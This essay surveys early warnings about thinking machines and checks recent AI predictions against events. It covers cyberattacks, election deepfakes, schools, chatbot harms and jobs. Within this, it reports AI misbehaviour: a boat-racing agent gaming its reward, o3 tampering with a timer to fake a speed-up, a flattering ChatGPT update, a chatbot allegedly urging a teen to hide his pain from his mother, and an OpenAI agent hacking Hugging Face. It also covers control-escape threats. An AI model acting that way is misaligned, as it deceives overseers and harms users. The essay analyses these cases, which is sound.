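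Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, discussed the danger of thinking machines on the radio in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not argue that they would be hostile.

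Turing seems to have been serious about the danger from machines, though *Mocking AI Panic* presents him as a joker too, because he once said that we were in similar danger of being superseded by the pig or the rat. He made that joke in *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, but went on to say that the danger from machines was much closer and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". He guessed that it would arrive within a thousand years, if at all.

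### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He made the most detailed early argument that machines might be dangerous, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). It has four steps:

1. A machine that learns can do things its designers did not foresee.
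2. It may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished.
3. It pursues the goal that people gave it, which may leave out something they care about.
4. A mistake in stating the goal can therefore lead to disaster before anyone is able to correct it.

Wiener had a real example of the first step. A checkers (draughts) program adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board according to which games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

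He illustrated the third step with stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener thought machines would carry out instructions just as literally. A bottle factory programmed to maximise production might bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy. A machine that learned to fight nuclear war from a war game might win by the game's scoring while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

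Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once we have started it, we must be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The machine in his examples does exactly what someone told it to do, and his argument does not require it to hate people or want power.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, "as specified in advance", or follow from them by rules the programmer also specified.

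Much of Samuel's reply is compatible with what Wiener said. Wiener was worried about the difference between what programmers specify and what they want, and Samuel concedes, with the phrase "as specified in advance", that a machine will follow the specification. His reply answers people who imagine a machine developing a grudge, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine harms the owner by following its instructions.

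Samuel made a better argument when he told *Fortune* magazine that people would necessarily stay on top, because to teach a machine to be intelligent they would need to understand intelligence better than the machine did. He thought his own program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do an unimaginative analysis that would have taken him years (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*).

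Samuel admitted one apparent exception. If somebody built a machine as complex as the brain, with connections that strengthened as it learned, it might act independently of people. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, was already learning to recognise letters in roughly this way. But Samuel put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night.

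Burck supported him with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But the article gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices, so the estimate was nearly a hundred million times too high. Modern counts of the brain's connections are much higher, but would still put the total in the trillions of dollars.

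### Good and Weizenbaum

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, explained how machines might quickly surpass people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that was better at it than people could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good described this "explosion" in 1959 and developed the idea in a 1965 paper on what he called the ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

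Good thought human survival might depend on building such a machine early, but by 1970 he was arguing that people could not rely on switching it off. In a passage quoted in lukeprog's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), the machine recommends its own operators, choosing older men who do not fear for their jobs, and eventually replaces them with robots. Good hoped that experts would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

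Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about how people reacted to machines that were not intelligent at all. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. *Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986) explains that if a user mentioned their mother, ELIZA asked to hear more about their family. If it had no suitable reply, it asked whether the remark was connected with something the user had mentioned earlier using the word "my".

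Weizenbaum was shocked when people believed that the program understood them, and when others proposed using such programs for cheap therapy on a large scale. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that thinking of people as machines would lead us to treat them badly. Unlike Good's fear, his did not depend on future technology. ELIZA had already shown that people readily believe a simple program understands them, but it had not shown that they would treat one another worse as a result.

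In his book's chapter "Incomprehensible Programs", Weizenbaum also argues that programmers can get a program to work by trial and error without thoroughly understanding it. If he was right, people could build a capable machine without the superior understanding that Samuel thought would keep them in charge.

### A false prophet?

In the 2023 essay that Andreessen linked to, Anslow presents Wiener as an early version of today's AI alarmists. The press took Wiener's warnings seriously, he writes, because Wiener was an expert. Freethink's reprint of the essay, *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, includes the newspaper headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Anslow writes that neither Wiener's prophecies nor Butler's came true, "but this time — like last time — it is different". Samuel had reached a similar verdict by 1981, writing in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that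 Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and that his fears were "largely unjustified".

Anslow is right about some of Wiener's predictions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. According to an old news report reproduced by Afflictor, he estimated that robot factories would become established in 10 or 20 years, barring another great war or political upheaval. That period passed and the prediction was wrong. American manufacturing employment rose from about 14 million people in 1950 to nearly 18 million in 1970.

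Wiener's warning about control was different because it was conditional. He wrote that "if the machines become more and more efficient" and operate at a higher psychological level, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer. A reader commenting on the Pessimists Archive essay objected that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it was to build such machines, and that nobody had come close until now.

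Suppose that in 1960 one person thought a machine cleverer than its makers would probably escape their control, and another thought it almost certainly would not. Both would have expected no takeover while nobody had built such a machine. Fifty years without one would therefore not have tested the first person's prediction, and neither person would have had a reason to change their mind about what a clever machine would do.

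People can abuse this defence by saying for ever that a prophecy's conditions have not yet arrived. Wiener also said that the machines of 1960 were already far more hazardous than those of Butler's day, and that automatic systems were probably in use for push-button war. No machine of that era started a war, which is some evidence that he exaggerated the immediate danger, though people also kept control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as he would have wanted.

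The early record counts heavily against confident dates. In 1965 Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years late. A sensible reader in 1970 would have added decades to such forecasts.

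But late forecasts can also mislead sceptics. Grabiner describes how the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in 1972 that predictions like Simon's had not come true, and argued that they never could. Computers now play chess far better than any person, translate between languages and prove important new theorems. Dreyfus was right that the optimists had misjudged the difficulty, but wrong to conclude that what they predicted was impossible.

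### Samuel's reply today

In one sense, Samuel's statement is still true, because everything an AI system does comes from its code, its training data and what users type. But Simon and his colleague Allen Newell argued in the 1960s that the same is true of people, whose behaviour comes from their genes and what they have since absorbed. Parents contribute a good deal to both without knowing how their child will turn out.

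The reply has held up poorly as a claim about control. Developers of large AI models write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in an artificial neural network until its outputs improve, rather than rules for composing a poem or fixing a program. Engineers have used a distant descendant of the Perceptron to build systems that can converse and write software, though nobody fully understands how they do it. Samuel expected machines to advance only as people came to understand thinking, and Weizenbaum's chapter on incomprehensible programs describes the situation better than he did.

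Evidence now also supports the third step of Wiener's argument. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and scored more than human players usually did. In 2025 the research group METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 instead tampered with the timer to make the program appear fast.

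The second example does not quite fit Wiener's stories about genies. Today's models interpret requests much less literally than he expected, and usually work out what a badly worded one means. When METR asked o3 whether the user had wanted this sort of cheating, it answered no ten times out of ten. A machine can therefore describe correctly what we want and still do something else, and more careful instructions alone will not solve that problem.

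Researchers caught both of these failures, and neither did much harm. The failures support Wiener's account of how a machine can go wrong, but they are not evidence that people will be unable to stop one. Whether people can depends on how capable the machines become and how much people let them do unsupervised. Similar warnings from the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, and from researchers at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, were also mostly about machines that did not yet exist. Anslow could reasonably say in 2023 that such warnings had a long history of being premature. That history becomes less relevant as AI systems become able to do the things Wiener's warning assumed, and it becomes more important to test the systems themselves.

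## Predictions about AI since 2019 that can now be checked

Wiener and Good warned about machines that nobody had yet built. Since 2019, companies, officials and doctors have issued warnings about AI systems that already existed, and some of those warnings were specific enough to check against what happened.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write about a page of plausible text from a short opening. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four ways people might misuse such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The company therefore released only a much smaller version.

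Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reports that academics who worked on language processing mostly thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Survey readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72, so there was little left to gain by withholding it. Extremism researchers had shown they could train GPT-2 to write white supremacist and jihadist propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". No wave of misuse followed the full release.

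OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, but the company was also right that the technology in general was making fake content cheaper. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, includes many cases in which criminals or government hackers used later models for phishing and impersonation. The prediction partly came true, but several years late and with much better models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

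Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic, which made a similar decision on 7 April 2026. It gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a flaw that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have such models, that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive, and that the consequences "could be severe".

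Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that the Mythos announcement had combined, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take it over. Epoch estimates that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, based on about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

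The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who had helped to raise the alarm about the model, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50 per cent.

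In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. The restriction may still have been necessary, because the delay gave Anthropic's partners time to look for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

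Attackers did soon acquire similar abilities. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compares popular software before and after each security update, infers what the update fixed, and attacks sites that have not installed it. Google's analysts believe no human took part at any stage. They also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had used before the software's makers knew of them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. August may have been an unusual month, and AI did not necessarily find those flaws.

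*AI Hacking Incidents* counts 27 reported attacks involving AI in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. These are counts of published reports, and journalists and security firms now look much harder for AI than they did in 2024, but a change from none to 79 is too large for publicity alone to explain. Anthropic correctly predicted that these abilities would spread, but the severe damage it feared has not been clearly visible so far, perhaps partly because defenders had a head start.

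### Deepfakes in elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, drawing on its annual survey of experts, ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It warned that AI would make forgery easier just as about three billion people were due to vote. Within days, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the calls, and regulators fined him $6 million.

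The flood of AI election fakes that many people expected did not follow. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of political AI content from 2024 elections around the world. In half of them nobody was trying to deceive voters; some candidates, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, by hiring an impersonator or relabelling an old video. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 AI fakes that went viral during the British, French and European elections that year. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the false political and social claims its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

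Such counts miss fakes shared in private messages, and Meta had an interest in a low number. They also miss cases where people dismiss real evidence as fake, as Donald Trump did in August 2024 when he claimed that AI had created a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. But a forgery that swung a national election would probably have left some trace. The most plausible case is a fake recording released in Slovakia two days before the September 2023 election, in which a party leader seemed to discuss buying votes. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

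The prediction was wrong about 2024. Forgers have kept trying since. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote. The 2024 counts are a poor guide to the American elections of November 2026, because by then anyone could make a convincing video cheaply, so those elections need a separate count.

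### ChatGPT in schools

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, weeks after its release, because of "negative impacts on student learning" and worries about accuracy. In May, David Banks, the head of the city's schools, lifted the ban and blamed it on "knee-jerk fear". He did so before anyone had good evidence about ChatGPT's effect on learning, so the reversal does not show that the fear was wrong, even though the episode looks like a typical technology panic.

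Cheating was many teachers' greatest fear about AI. Researchers at Stanford surveyed three American high schools before and after ChatGPT appeared and found that the share of pupils who admitted to cheating recently had stayed about the same, at roughly 60 to 70 per cent, but those surveys ended in 2023. Among British undergraduates, the share who used AI for assessed work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025, according to the Higher Education Policy Institute, and 18 per cent had put AI-written text directly into their work. Many students use AI only to explain ideas, which is not cheating, but teachers can rarely tell when AI has written the work itself. When Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted ChatGPT's answers to take-home psychology exams, markers missed 94 per cent of them.

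Controlled experiments give better evidence about learning, and they show that the tool's design matters a great deal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with only textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutoring version that gave hints and withheld answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only textbooks and notes, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the textbook group.

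By contrast, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class on the same material. New York's officials were therefore right that the product they blocked would harm learning, at least if pupils used it to get answers, but wrong if they thought any use of AI would. These experiments lasted weeks at most, so they did not measure how years of use affect children.

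### Suicides and delusions

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that chatbots would feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that a chatbot's replies seem so human that users half believe someone is there while knowing that no one is, and that this confusion could encourage delusions.

By 2025 doctors and journalists had described many people who became convinced, over weeks of talking with a chatbot, that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious and had chosen them. Chatbots can encourage such beliefs by agreeing too readily. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Østergaard and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found a few dozen whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most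 often by reinforcing delusions. The number harmed could be higher, since many doctors do not ask about chatbots, or lower, since some of those patients would have become delusional anyway.

Families have also blamed chatbots for suicides. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. According to his parents' lawsuit, ChatGPT told him it was wise for now not to tell his mother about his pain. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts of the messages could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and discourage someone from talking to their family in another.

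OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harms. In a government survey, about 1.4 per cent of American adults said they had made a suicide plan during 2023, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people at risk. It may help some of them. In a trial of 210 adults, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College reduced depression more than being on a waiting list did.

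Østergaard predicted only that vulnerable people would have such delusions, and this has happened. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots have raised the overall number of suicides or psychotic episodes. As with *Werther*, a few well-documented cases are good evidence that harm is possible, but we can't reliably estimate from them how common it is.

### Entry-level jobs

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. People had made similar predictions in the 1930s and 1960s, but this time researchers could track employment in individual occupations almost monthly.

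*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers had cut young people's jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them.

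Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the cause predates ChatGPT. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before its release. If firms stop hiring, employment falls only gradually, as people leave and nobody replaces them. It falls fastest among 22- to 25-year-olds, who also leave the group by turning 26. Rising interest rates could have caused such a hiring freeze.

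This explains how the decline could have started without AI, but it doesn't explain as well why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, also find that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But they report that it shrinks when they allow for education, that some of it predates widespread use of AI, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

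Other researchers disagree too, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises their conflicting results. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that adopting AI was not the main reason for the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. Even Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference between exposed and unexposed occupations in a separate study of US government survey data.

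Unemployment has so far come nowhere near 10 to 20 per cent, and the payroll study found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But Amodei's five years run until 2030, so his prediction is undecided. If AI is causing the gap, the pattern may be similar to that of the handloom weavers, who lost badly while total employment held up.

### Right about capability, unsure about harm

Each of these warnings was partly a forecast of what AI would be able to do, and most people have been bad at forecasting that. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with results. The public underestimated progress most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took between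 six and 18.

Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the typical AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 28 years early, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. The chess milestone that Herbert Simon forecast came 30 years late. A reader in 1970 would have been right to add decades to AI forecasts like his, but doing so would have made these recent forecasts less accurate.

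Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued publicly for fast progress, but test scores leave little room for favouritism. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Someone who correctly predicts what AI can do may therefore still be wrong about its effects.

Harm usually requires several things besides a capable machine. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will become good enough to help with some crime, a 50 per cent chance that criminals will then use it, and a 20 per cent chance that defences will then fail. That puts the chance of serious harm at 5 per cent. When the capability arrives, the chance doubles to 10 per cent, so the danger should be taken more seriously but is still unlikely. The election forecasts went wrong at the later steps. Forgers had the tools in 2024, but many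 campaigns did not need them, and voters mostly believed what already suited them.

### How the verdicts compare

| Prediction | Who and when | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Language models will mass-produce fake text | OpenAI, 2019 | Partly borne out |
| Models like Mythos will spread and make attacks worse | Anthropic, 2026 | Partly borne out |
| AI forgery will seriously disrupt the 2024 elections | World Economic Forum, 2024 | Failed |
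| ChatGPT will harm pupils' learning | New York City schools, 2023 | Partly borne out |
| Chatbots will feed delusions in vulnerable people | Østergaard, 2023 | Borne out |
| AI could remove half of entry-level office jobs | Amodei, 2025 | Undecided |

Of the six predictions, one came true, three partly came true, one failed and one is undecided. They have held up better than the alarms about radio, comics and television. Their record is closer to that of the alarms about railways, where tales of madness were false but crashes did kill people. The partly correct warnings mostly identified a real danger but misjudged its size or timing.

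Six predictions are too few for a reliable percentage, and choosing different ones would change the count. For example, Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Hospitals still need radiologists, so including his prediction would add a failure. The count would also gain a success if it included early warnings that people would use deepfakes to make fake pornography of real women.

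These results have little direct bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction. The 2024 elections could have gone the same way even if AI will one day kill everyone. People also had time to respond to all of these problems. New York lifted its ban, OpenAI withdrew its update and software companies fixed the flaws in their software, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

Many people dismissed the fear that AI could cause human extinction because they thought very capable AI was decades away. Todd's results weaken that reason, but they don't show that such systems would escape control. Failures of control are more relevant evidence. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though Otto reports that it did not seem to be after specific targets.

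## Why technology panics recur and why they fade

New York's schools banned ChatGPT and lifted the ban four months later, before researchers had good evidence of how it affected learning. Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, thinks evidence about a new technology usually comes too late. While looking for a historical anecdote to open her doctoral thesis on teenagers and social media, she found Mary Preston's 1941 article on children and radio thrillers. She told Feifer on the Pessimists Archive podcast that the article felt like the conversation she had been having for three years, "just 80 years before". Her 2020 paper calls the recurring pattern of technology panics Sisyphean, after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and divides it into four stages.

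The cycle starts with panic creation, when a new technology takes up more and more of children's time and adults connect it with a problem that already worries them, such as delinquency in the 1950s or teenage depression now. Orben blames much of this on technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main cause of social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one study, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who think this way tend to expect a device to affect every child alike, for better or worse.

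In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians take up the panic but leave scientists to answer the difficult question of whether the technology does harm. American officials did this when they paid for 23 studies of television violence. Politicians win headlines by defending children against an unpopular industry, which is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. Orben's example is Estes Kefauver, who ran for president after making his name in the comic book hearings, but it is a weak one because televised hearings on organised crime had already made him famous and he had already run in 1952.

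Researchers then start over with each new technology. Psychologists have no agreed theory of how media affect people that they could carry over from television to phones, so they first ask whether the new technology harms children in general. That question is too broad to have a useful answer. After some years they study particular kinds of children and content, and whether unhappy children seek the technology out. Film and radio researchers were already studying differences between children in the 1930s and early 1940s, and in 1951 a later researcher complained that the field went through the same stages with every new medium.

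In the last stage, the evidence arrives after the technology has become part of daily life. Orben draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time people can see a technology's bad effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. She thinks most panics end when people start worrying about a newer technology, which restarts the cycle.

Social media research has been slow. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues (2025) still called the evidence on social media's effects inconclusive, 21 years after Facebook's launch. But researchers can draw on some earlier work, since they studied Facebook's arrival much as others had studied television's.

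Worry about AI has not replaced worry about social media. In June 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, the British government was going ahead with a social media ban for children. Scientists had told a parliamentary committee that there was "very little" evidence of phones harming children, according to *'Neuroscience can't pinpoint an exact age'* (Nield, 2026). In *Let's Not Wait for Court Cases to Address Cognitive Harms in Education*, Travers-Hayward (2026) even uses the lawsuits over social media as a reason to regulate AI in schools now.

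Orben criticises how scientists and governments respond to panics, but she does not claim that every fear was baseless. She writes that a harmful technology will eventually appear, and she wants society to be able to recognise it quickly. Citing her cycle as proof that fears of AI are false is therefore a misreading.

### Getting evidence sooner

Orben and Matias (2025) proposed some remedies in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, with AI in mind as well as social media. They think technology companies leave safety research to university scientists but withhold the data those scientists need. Good evidence therefore comes late, governments hesitate to regulate without it, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research.

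According to the University of Cambridge, the two authors want the public to report harms to registries, as people already do with polluted rivers. They also propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", the amount researchers and officials need before they start testing remedies. Expert panels or affected communities could set this threshold, and it would be lower for a company that obstructed research.

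Acting on less evidence saves time if the fear is right, but it also makes mistakes more likely. In the 1950s, American senators and publishers decided not to wait for proof that comics were harmful, and the resulting code survived in some form until 2011. Orben and Matias would at least test whether a remedy works. Registries cannot show how common a harm is unless someone also counts the people who used the product safely.

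In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers correct the known faults of social media studies before producing a wave of similar studies on children and AI.

### Three reasons an alarm can end

Orben's cycle explains why people move on to a new worry, but it does not establish whether they were right to drop the old one. The technology may have done little or no harm. Rules, better design or users' growing skill may have reduced the harm. Or the harm may have continued and people may have grown used to it.

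It is hard to tell from public opinion alone whether a fear faded because people got used to a technology or because they learned that it was safe. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, which could happen for either reason. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some concerns about AI may fade as the technology becomes "more familiar and better understood", but people can become familiar with a danger without understanding it any better.

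A better method is to compare the level of concern with the measured harm:

- If the technology was harmless, harm stayed low as more people used it, even where nobody took precautions.
- If safeguards worked, people introduced a measure against a known cause of harm, the harm fell, and concern fell afterwards. Places without the measure went on suffering.
- If people grew used to the harm, concern fell while the harm stayed level or rose.

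Estimates of both fear and harm can be wrong. Nobody polled Victorian passengers, so historians have to judge their fears from newspapers and letters. Harm can look low because a company has hidden it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on their products for decades, and predicts similar behaviour from technology companies.

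| Alarm | What happened to the harm | Safeguards | Likeliest reason concern faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many books | The number of books kept growing | Indexes, reference books | Skill and habituation |
| Heresy in print | Heresy spread, as censors feared | Censorship, which failed | Later generations welcomed the result |
| Novels | No good figures; probably a few suicides | Scattered bans | Probably harmless to most readers |
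| Railway madness | No good evidence of any | None needed | Harmless |
| Railway crashes | Yearly passenger deaths fell from over 80 (1874) to none (1901) | Brakes, signalling | Safeguards |
| Telegraph | Interruptions continued | Editors' checks on false news | Habituation |
| Overhead wires | Danger in the street largely disappeared | Burial | Safeguards |
| Cars | Yearly deaths rose from 17,870 (1923) to 31,204 (1930) | Traffic codes; federal car standards only after 1966 | Habituation and industry campaigns |
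| Radio thrillers | No sign of mass addiction | Few | Mostly harmless |
| Comics | No visible fall in delinquency after the code | Comics Code | Mostly harmless |
| Television violence | Small effects at most | Few | Mostly harmless |
| Video games | Youth violence fell as games spread | Age ratings | Mostly harmless |
| Social media | Still in dispute | Age limits, lawsuits | Has not faded |
| Automation in the 1960s | Unemployment fell, but some workers lost badly | Tax cuts, public spending | Less harmful than people feared |
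| Machines escaping control | Nobody had built such machines | None | Faded without a test |

The existence of a safeguard does not show that it worked. Concern about both comics and railway crashes faded after safeguards arrived, but only the railway safeguards clearly reduced the harm. Concern about cars faded while deaths were still rising, which is the best evidence of habituation.

The early fear of machines escaping control doesn't fit any of the three explanations, because it faded before anyone could test it.

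### The year 2000 bug

An alarm is especially hard to classify when the harm never comes, because there is no rise or fall in harm to compare with concern. The best-known example is the year 2000 (Y2K) bug. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a program could mistake 2000 for 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives an early example from 1992, when Mary Bandar, aged 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88".

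By the late 1990s people feared power cuts, vanished bank records and planes failing in flight, and some stored food and water. When 1 January 2000 passed with only minor faults, many people concluded that consultants had invented the problem. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from about $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

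Engineers could check whether the danger was real by setting a clock forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did it at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. About a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Engineers missed a fault in a computer system at nine British hospitals. The system got women's dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome.

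But the alarm went well beyond these faults. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment such as lifts to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which only about three had a problem.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year, but Italy had no serious trouble. Small firms and schools that had done nothing were mostly fine too. Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, but thinks organisations should otherwise have fixed faults as they appeared.

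Defenders of the spending reply that these places had prepared more than they seemed to. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) notes that large companies in Italy and Spain did not ignore the problem, even if their governments were less active in public. Starting late was also cheaper. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between countries, the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few pennies because programmers developed automatic tools. Latecomers could also learn which devices others had already found safe.

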